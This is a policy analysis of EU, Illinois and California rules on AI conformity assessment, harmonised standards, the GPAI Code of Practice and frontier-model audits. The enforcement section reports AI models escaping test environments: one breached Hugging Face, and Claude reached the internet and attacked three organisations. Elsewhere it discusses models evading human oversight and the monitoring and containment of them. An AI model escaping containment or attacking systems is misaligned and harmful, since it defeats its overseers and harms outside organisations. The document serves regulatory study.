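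The company can then apply the CE marking, which shows that a product meets the EU rules that require the marking. For software, this can be a digital mark in the interface. If a notified body has taken part in the assessment, its number follows the letters "CE". The CV-ranking tool's mark will have no number, so a customer could infer that nobody outside the company had to check the tool. The last step before sale is to register the tool in the EU database.

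A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. Redesigning the results page wouldn't count, but switching to a new language model probably would if the developer hadn't planned for the change in the original assessment and it could affect the tool's compliance, for example by changing how the tool ranks women.

Internal control is quick and fairly cheap, but the developer doesn't learn whether a market surveillance authority would agree with its conclusion, and the authority can still find the tool unlawful. Jacobs and colleagues add that the CE marking doesn't protect a company against product liability.

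### Assessment by a notified body

A company that sells software to shops for reading customers' emotions from their faces would normally have to follow the procedure in Annex VII. The company applies to a notified body of its choice and submits its quality management procedures, a list of the systems they cover and the technical documentation for each system. The notified body assesses the quality management procedures and gives reasons for its decision.

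The notified body also examines the system. It can access the training and test data when it needs to, and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, the body must run its own. It can inspect the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. If the system fails the assessment because of its training data, the company has to retrain it before applying again.

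A certificate for a listed use lasts up to four years, and the company can renew it after a reassessment. Until it expires, the notified body audits the company periodically and may test the system again. The company must report changes that could affect compliance. Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control has no equivalent of these later audits. The developer of the CV-ranking tool assesses its quality management system once, and the next formal check may come only when the developer substantially modifies the tool.

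Annex VII reduces doubt about the adequacy of a risk assessment more than internal control does, because a notified body with experience of other systems has examined the system. It does less to let the developer rely on the result, because the notified body can withdraw the certificate and an authority can disagree with it.

### Capacity for outside assessment

A notified body may assess only the types of AI for which a member state has designated it. The 2026 amendment classifies these types with two sets of codes, one for products and biometric uses and one for the underlying technology, such as systems that process images or text. A body competent to assess face recognition from images might not be competent to assess emotion recognition from voices. The Commission publishes the list of designated bodies, and a company has to check that a listed body's codes cover the system it wants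 assessed.

When they amended the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council named delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason compliance burdens were heavier than expected. They did not say how many bodies had been designated to assess AI. They also made designation easier. A body that already assesses products such as medical devices can apply for designation under the AI Act and the product law at the same time, where the product law provides for this. Under certain conditions, it can assess AI in those products before its designation under the AI Act, but it must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin.

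A shortage of assessors would probably affect biometric systems first, because the requirements apply to them earlier and they have no existing group of product assessors. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office will usually be responsible for the outside assessment. But the Commission must give the work to a notified body, which the company pays, so this arrangement doesn't add assessment capacity.

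### AI inside products with their own procedure

If a lift contains software that checks whether the doors are clear, the manufacturer assesses the software as part of the procedure it already follows for lifts. This avoids two separate assessments of one lift.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue that these borrowed procedures often fit AI poorly. Their employer accredits certifiers, so it has some interest in more certification, but they base their argument on a detailed comparison of the laws.

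Most of the product laws draw on a common set of procedures, called modules. Under Modules B and C, for example, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then declares that later units match it. This works well for a steel cable, but software may keep learning after installation or fail in ways that nobody could predict from the specimen. Jacobs and colleagues consider a one-off examination of such systems inconclusive. They want the assessor to also examine how the company handles changes and unexpected failures, and to keep checking while the system is in use.

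The Annex VII procedure assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. Its closest equivalent among the conformity assessment modules is H1, which few of the product laws offer. The laws on lifts and cableways are among those that do.

The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have added an audit of the quality management system but dropped the rule that the assessor must examine the AI system's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some products would then get an audit of the company but no test of the AI. The final text meets this objection by requiring both an assessment of the quality management system and an examination of the technical documentation, along with the periodic audits from Annex VII. It also moves machinery out of this group. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law, and these requirements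 must apply by 2 August 2028.

Jacobs and colleagues' criticism of how the Act classifies products is still valid. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment, and most of those laws predate serious consideration of AI. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, even some in the highest risk class. They give the example of custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could cause death. This software would be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which the CV-ranking tool has to meet.

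Manufacturers that apply harmonised standards can sometimes avoid assessment by a notified body. The amendment confirms that they keep this option when a product includes high-risk AI, but they must then also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI requirements. Most of the harmonised standards for AI don't exist yet.

### The missing standards

A harmonised standard would greatly help the developer of the CV-ranking tool. According to the European Commission's request for the standards, the presumption of conformity can cover the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. An authority challenging the tool would have to show what was wrong with it, instead of waiting for the developer to prove that its own method was good enough.

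The Commission sent its first request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service, partly because the first request came more than a year before the EU published the final Act, so the experts began work while the Act's text could still change. The normal procedure is also slow. A joint committee drafts the standard, national members comment and vote, and a second, formal vote follows.

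In October 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure. It allowed a draft to skip the formal vote after a positive first vote and asked the committee to have small groups of experts finish the drafts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Comments on a draft that skips the formal vote are left for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A trade union could therefore convince everyone that a bias test has a serious flaw, and the flawed version would still be published first. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of lost consensus and serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC call the change exceptional and temporary.

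EN 18286, the first of the requested standards, came out in July 2026. It covers the quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard before referencing it in the Official Journal. EN 18286 became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

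The others were still in development that month. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the first part of a framework for trustworthy AI, a checklist for managing AI risks, and a draft on AI risk management called prEN 18228. This draft matters most for Article 9. Until it or something similar becomes a harmonised standard, the CV-ranking tool's developer can get a presumption that its procedures are sound, but not that it has managed the tool's risks properly.

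Standards also cost money to read. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* page offered even the draft for sale, so a rejected applicant might have to pay to find out what the developer promised. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudswoman asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more openness about how the organisations develop the AI standards.

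### The new dates

The late standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment, delayed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

These dates are fixed, so if the risk management standard is still a draft in December 2027, the developer of the CV-ranking tool will have to comply without it. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale may also arrive late in the developer's preparations, because its deadline is 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

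If the developer sells the tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to that design only once it changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, selling one unit is enough to cover later units of the same design. This gives developers a reason to launch a system early and avoid improving it afterwards. The advantage probably won't last long for hiring software, since few developers can leave a language model unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which would include a version built for city councils.

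### Why ISO/IEC 42001 certification is not enough

Certification bodies already offer certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't set technical requirements for a particular system. Because it isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, certification doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity.

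Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" in the European standard means compliance with the whole AI Act. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could probably reuse many of its procedures and records for EN 18286, but it would still have to adapt them to the Act and then assess the AI system itself.

### A trial of self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, took an AI system through assessment, repair and reassessment. The system is part of an art installation in which a film changes according to the emotions that software infers from a viewer's face. They used a questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers six dimensions of trustworthy AI, and assessed two of them, reliability and fairness.

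The assessors rebuilt the original software, which was no longer maintained, and assessed the copy. They couldn't check it for fairness because the images had no labels for sex, age or race. They then added labels and more images, designed a larger model and repeated the assessment.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions identified correctly | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Model's confidence in its answers | 27% | 78.7% |
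| Accuracy gap between women and men | Not assessed | 3.6 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not assessed | 7.9 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not assessed | 45.6% |

The confidence figure was the most useful finding. The software chooses among four emotions, so a model that could not distinguish between them would assign 25 per cent to each. The first model's confidence was 27 per cent, barely higher. Anyone who read only the accuracy figure in the documentation would have missed this.

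The improved model passed on both dimensions, with accuracy above the 60 per cent minimum. This result calls for caution because the two models were tested on different images, so the 14-point rise in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the better design. The new model's confidence is also about ten points higher than its accuracy. If both figures are averages over the same answers, the model has gone from underconfident to overconfident. Autischer and colleagues also built the system themselves, assessed it and decided that it passed.

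They state that the result falls short of legal compliance. Harmonised standards were missing, and the Fraunhofer questionnaire is neither a harmonised standard nor the procedure that the Act prescribes. A developer would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after sale and a formal conformity assessment. The developer couldn't currently self-certify this system, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics and, without harmonised standards or common specifications for all the requirements, a notified body would have to assess it.

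### The case for self-assessment

The study nevertheless gives some support to self-assessment. Autischer and colleagues could act on each problem as they found it because they had the code and the data. They also found that much of the documentation came naturally from the work rather than being reconstructed at the end. An outside assessor who read only the first model's documentation would have seen an accuracy of 54 per cent and might not have investigated further.

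The Act's preamble gives a more practical reason. Professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but the risks from AI are of a different kind. For example, a certifier who is good at testing lift doors may know very little about discrimination in hiring. The lawmakers therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

Outside assessment also delays new versions. Suppose the CV-ranking tool's developer substantially changes its language model four times a year, and each assessment takes three months and costs €30,000. Certification would cost €120,000 a year, and each version would be ready for sale just as the next one was due. The developer would either fall behind its competitors or stop making improvements, including ones that reduce bias.

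These arguments are reasonable while standards are missing and assessors are inexperienced, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. The employee who checks the file works for a company that wants to sell the tool, and under Annex VI nobody audits her conclusion afterwards. Self-assessment therefore depends heavily on authorities asking for files and testing products. The Commission can also extend Annex VII to hiring software and other listed uses by secondary legislation, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available.

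### Whether a process can settle what is acceptable

Suppose the developer tests two versions of the CV-ranking tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women, and counts how many of each reach the part of the list that recruiters usually read.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men near the top | 400 | 375 |
| Qualified women near the top | 360 | 365 |
| Gap | 4 points | 1 point |
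| All qualified applicants near the top | 760 | 740 |

Version B is fairer between men and women, but recruiters see 20 fewer qualified people. Article 9's requirement that developers reduce risks as far as technically feasible supports Version B, but the article also refers to an appropriate balance among the requirements, which include accuracy. A developer could defend either version, and could also argue that even a one-point gap is too much when the tool ranks a million people.

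A process standard would improve this decision. It could require the developer to choose its measure of fairness before testing, compare alternatives, consult people who represent applicants, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why. A developer that had never tested for differences between the sexes, or that set its threshold after seeing the results, would fail. This narrows what might count as adequate, which the earlier example of firms and fines suggests is valuable. But two developers could follow every step and still sell different versions, because the process doesn't determine how many qualified men should lose their chance in exchange for a smaller gap.

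The questionnaire's questions were good, but for the art installation, too, the answers depended on what the assessors thought was at stake for people watching a film. Autischer and colleagues accepted a gap of nearly eight points between racial groups. They also accepted the poor results for people over 70, partly because older people were not the installation's main audience, but said this weakness would need fixing before certification in other settings.

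A standard could set a numerical limit, such as a maximum gap of two points. Developers would then know when they had done enough, as they do with China's pass marks. But setting the limit means deciding how much unequal treatment society should tolerate, and a technical committee has a weak claim to make that decision. Smith counts 17 outside organisations that could comment on the draft of EN 18286, including the trade union confederation and the European network of equality bodies. Their comments help, but they don't make the committee accountable to job applicants. A limit would have more legitimacy in legislation or in common specifications from the Commission. A single limit would also suit some uses badly, since a two-point gap may matter more in a test for university admission than in a search for temporary staff.

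A middle course would be for the Commission to include worked cases in the guidelines the Act requires it to issue on applying Articles 8 to 15. Each case could give test results like the ones above and a reasoned view on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The cases wouldn't bind a court, and a rejected applicant could still bring a discrimination claim. But the developer of the CV-ranking tool would at least learn whether a four-point gap was likely to be judged unacceptable.

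## The EU AI Office and the risk assessments of frontier developers

The company that built the language model inside the CV-ranking tool has separate duties if its model is among the most capable. Like the tool's developer, it decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it must also send its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office at about the time of release. The AI Office can question the assessment, but the company doesn't need its approval to release the model.

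### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default means those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't specify how much of this is enough. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

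The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the detailed guidance on risk assessment. Independent experts led the drafting, with several rounds of comments from developers and civil society. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider a new threshold, a fast way to contest the classification, or a public statement that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. Without one of these, a company whose model is just over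 the threshold doesn't know whether the AI Office will expect as much of it as of OpenAI.

### Identifying the risks

A signatory starts with a Framework, a company-wide document that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For each model, it then has to assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
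- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer judges whether any other risk is systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

Suppose the company finds that its model rates women's CVs slightly lower than men's. The Code mentions discrimination among the risks to consider, and thousands of employers may use products built on the model. But Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm had a similar fault years ago, so the company could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and leave it out of its assessment. The developer of the CV-ranking tool would then have to address it under Article 9.

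The Code also lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, in three groups.

| Group | Sources listed | Examples relevant to cyber-attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (what the model can do) | 14 | Hacking, long-term planning, evading human oversight |
| Propensities (what it tends to do) | 10 | Ignoring legal duties, resisting changes to its goals |
| Affordances and context (what it has access to and where it operates) | 13 | Access to tools, little human oversight, weak infrastructure security |

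Like the GDPR's nine criteria, these list what the assessor should consider but give no weights. They also lack a rule of thumb like the one for the GDPR criteria, that "two are usually enough".

### Analysing one risk

To assess the risk of cyber-attacks, the company first gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models. It then tests the model, perhaps by telling it to break into practice computer networks. Some of the testing has to be open-ended, so that staff can find unexpected behaviour. The company also works out how real harm might follow, for instance if a criminal group used the model against hospitals, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be.

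The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate", so an official comparing two developers' reports may find a percentage in one and an adjective in the other.

The methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. This prevents developers from using old tests on new models. The standard is also uncertain and rises over time, so tests that were good enough in January may not be good enough in June.

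### The developer's own acceptance criteria

The developer next divides the risk into tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer also adds a safety margin, because tests may understate the model's abilities and users may get around its safeguards. The developer may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risk acceptable under its own criteria.

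The Code doesn't set the tiers or the margin. Suppose two developers test equally capable models on the same 40 practice break-ins.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful break-ins | 14 | 14 |
| Next risk tier starts at | 20 | 15 |
| Safety margin | 4 | 4 |
| Stronger safeguards needed from | 16 | 11 |
| Result | Releases the model now | Adds safeguards first |

Both developers have followed the same steps. Each must justify its tiers. The AI Office could find A's justification too weak, but until then A can't tell whether 20 was too high, because the EU expects developers to run the tests but lets them choose the pass mark. China publishes pass marks for chatbots but has no test for risks of this kind.

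There is a fair argument for this, since nobody knows how well success in practice networks predicts harm in real ones, and a figure written into the Code in 2025 would probably be obsolete by now. But A also earns money sooner because it chose the higher figure.

### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

Independent evaluators also have to test the model before release. "Independent" means they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The analysis *GPAI Code of Practice*, by the Dutch AI organisation ALLAI, counts this requirement among the Code's strengths but warns of potential loopholes.

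The Code allows two exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluators. A developer can go without them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the same risk. The developer has to justify either exception to the AI Office.

The exception based on a reference model is more worrying. A model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. A newer model qualifies if its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent in its report. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. But the AI Office doesn't have to agree with the report, so a developer's own conclusion about one model can excuse the next from outside testing.

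After release, the developer has to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

### The Model Report

The developer collects all of this in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the developer decided to proceed. It includes the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from the outside evaluators.

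Requiring these samples is sensible. A score of 14 out of 40 doesn't show whether the model nearly succeeded in the other 26 attempts or never understood the task, but an official who reads the transcripts may be able to tell.

The developer should give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except for national security. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it first sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Customers could therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before an official sees the full test results.

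A developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, such as an incident, a new tool for the model or a better testing method. If the developer deliberately makes a change to the model that has this effect, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It also updates the report on its most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions. The AI Office should therefore have more current information about these models than China's regulator gets from its register.

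### The legal effect of following the Code

A developer can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55, but under the European Commission's text, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Nor does adherence carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. A company that hasn't signed the Code must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account, so a signatory that makes a mistake may pay less.

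The AI Office has no deadline for replying to a Model Report, and a developer can release its model without a reply. If no reply comes, the developer can't tell whether the office found no fault with the report or hasn't read it yet. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an employer that has consulted the data protection authority can infer something from eight weeks of silence.

### Official help with the Code

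The Code does contain one small presumption, in Measure 8.1, which concerns who manages systemic risk inside the company. The measure divides the work into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A large developer will normally satisfy it with the following arrangement:

- a board committee or an independent body oversees risk management
- the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks these create
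- another executive, who doesn't run those businesses, supports and monitors the work
- a head of internal audit or a similar person checks that the process is adequate.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets this part of the Code. It uses the usual methods of legal interpretation, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then consider the surrounding text, related law and the purpose of the rule. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality (a duty should be no heavier than its aim requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should have a practical effect). It compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

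A checklist suits this subject well. It is much easier for an outsider to verify whether the executive who monitors risk also runs product development than whether a cyber risk is acceptable. But a company could complete every item and still choose Developer A's tier when Developer B's was right. A similar report on Measure 4.1, which covers acceptance criteria, would help developers more, because the Code offers far less guidance there.

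The report has limited legal weight. Signatories to the Code commit to interpreting the Code in line with any AI Office guidance, and the catalogue lists the Commission directorate that includes the AI Office as the report's author. That gives a developer some reason to expect the AI Office to accept the report's interpretation. However, the report answers a research question and offers recommendations, as a study normally does. Unless the AI Office adopts the report as guidance, a developer can cite the checklist in its defence but can't treat it as a safe harbour.

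Developers also get informal help. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. This probably helps those companies learn what the AI Office expects, but the conversations are private, so their competitors don't benefit.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after two serious incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 31 July, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their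 systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the companies.

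A company that ignores such a request can expect a second request, followed by a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or require specific measures. As a last resort, it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover.

By October, the Commission had turned its attention to the two incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

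The Commission asked for more information in November. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Code directly covers the question about changed risk assessments, because it gives a serious incident as an example of a reason to update a Model Report. A signatory should therefore be able to send the old version, the new version and a list of the changes. If the assessment had rated an escape during testing as very unlikely, officials could see whether the developer revised that estimate or only repaired the test environment.

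On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions, and their replies to the Commission are not public.

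So far, other developers have learned which subjects interest the AI Office, but not why it found the voluntary documents insufficient or what would have satisfied it. A reasoned decision in either case would be the first official account of when a frontier developer's assessment falls short, and it could be more useful to other developers than another set of guidelines.

### Whether the duty covers testing

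Both incidents happened during testing, and it is disputed whether Article 55 applies at that stage. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's jurisdiction, but Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

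Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it requires developers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, "development" would lose much of its meaning. But a court could reconcile the two provisions by limiting the duty to further development of models already on the market, so the companies would have a serious defence.

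The Code goes further than the lawyers' reading of the Act. Signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to reporting a serious cyber-attack within five days of learning that their model was involved. They also recognise that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI filed an incident report that the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

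OpenAI's choice was reasonable because a report that turns out to be unnecessary only takes some staff time and attracts unwanted publicity, while failing to file a required one could lead to a fine. But if the Commission used voluntary reports to start investigations it had no power to open, other companies would have good reason to report less.

### The demand for verification

According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU maintains that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans. Critics doubt that the Commission can tell a good assessment from a bad one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

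In November, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. The letter points out that the most demanding duties rest on the developers' own declarations, and it calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify them, for example by checking how much computing power a developer used and whether its test results are correct. According to Uuk, it also urges the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have answered it publicly.

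The signatories are right about the weakness. A Model Report could describe 14 successful break-ins when a more persistent tester would have managed 25, and an official reading it couldn't tell. The random samples help show whether the developer scored its tests honestly, but not whether the tests were hard enough.

The Commission already has the power to run its own evaluations, so it mainly lacks staff. If checking one report properly took five specialists two months, and 15 developers each filed two reports a year, the AI Office would need 25 specialists for this work alone. With 100 developers, it would need about 167. In 2025, the chairs of the drafting groups recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people and that the Commission pay technical staff much more, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. A unit of that size could check reports from 15 developers but not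 from 100, which is another reason to settle how many companies the duties should cover.

### Review compared with a certificate

On the day of release, the developer of a frontier model is less certain that its risk assessment will be accepted than it would be with a certificate. A certifier would already have reviewed and accepted the assessment, but the AI Office may not have opened the report and can object a year later.

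However, a certificate would remove less doubt than this suggests. The certifier would need a criterion for acceptable risk, and without one it would have to choose between A's tier and B's for the developer. The certificate would also go out of date whenever the model changed significantly, and it wouldn't settle whether the Act covers testing. The AI Office's comments come from the body that enforces the law, but the Office could still disagree with a certifier.

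Waiting for a certificate can also be expensive. Suppose a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion expects its new model to earn €100 million a month. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If certification delays the release by three months, the developer loses €300 million in earnings. Even if the certificate removed all risk of a fine, the wait would be worthwhile only if the developer otherwise had, by its own estimate, more than a 50 per cent chance of paying the maximum. If certification took one month, that threshold would be about 17 per cent.

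Most developers would therefore prefer to release the model despite the doubt. This calculation leaves out the harm a dangerous model could do to other people, which is the best argument for requiring developers to wait.

The AI Office could reduce much of the uncertainty without a power of approval. It could commit to answering each Model Report within, say, eight weeks, either by listing the points it considers inadequate or by stating that it has reviewed the report and has no questions for now. The answer wouldn't protect the developer if new evidence appeared. But Developer A would learn within two months whether the AI Office considered a threshold of 20 break-ins too high. If the AI Office also published its reasons without naming companies, Developer B could learn whether it had been too cautious.

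## Illinois and California: private auditors of AI developers

The EU's AI Office needs its own specialists to check frontier developers' risk assessments. Illinois gives much of the checking to private auditors, whom the largest developers must hire from 2028. California will approve organisations that assess AI risks, but developers will not have to use them.

### Who the Illinois law covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The audit applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that builds such a model and had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The developer of the CV-ranking tool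 is far too small to qualify, but the company that built the language model inside the tool may qualify.

Because both thresholds are numbers, most companies can tell whether the law applies to them. This is harder for companies that fine-tune (further train) an existing model. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a large bank slightly adjusts a frontier model that another company trained, the wording supports either including or excluding the other company's training from the bank's total.

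The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore does not cover a model that rates women's CVs too low, even if many employers use it.

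California and New York already had laws similar to the Illinois one. DLA Piper (2026) finds all three very close in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. The comparison below draws on *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary by lawyers at the firm Skadden.

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same, plus over $100 million in computing costs |
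| Revenue of a large developer | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | More than 50 | 100 |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | From 2028 | No | No |

An earlier version of California's frontier AI law would also have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the law. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill with the audit requirement in it.

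### What the auditor sees and reports

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could be dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators and the risks from using its models internally. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or the safeguards.

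The duty to hire an auditor starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The law doesn't give a date for the first report, so the public may not see one until 2029.

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones, so the developer decides who is competent, though the Attorney General may later disagree. Audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have well-developed standards for sampling records and documenting evidence, but these don't specify how many attempted break-ins are needed for a good test of a model's hacking ability.

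The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are understandable, since a leaked document might help someone steal a model, but they make it harder for the auditor to check a doubtful figure later. The law refers to materials and doesn't expressly let the auditor test the model.

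The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor's signature.

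Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law still lets the developer keep its redactions. The auditor may therefore know much more than the state. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, should receive Model Reports almost unredacted.

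### Compliance with the developer's own framework

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the law, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and the audit itself. It does not cover Section 15, on reporting incidents to the state, or Section 20, on protecting whistleblowers, although Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly as an audit of the act's obligations. An auditor would examine incidents only through the framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

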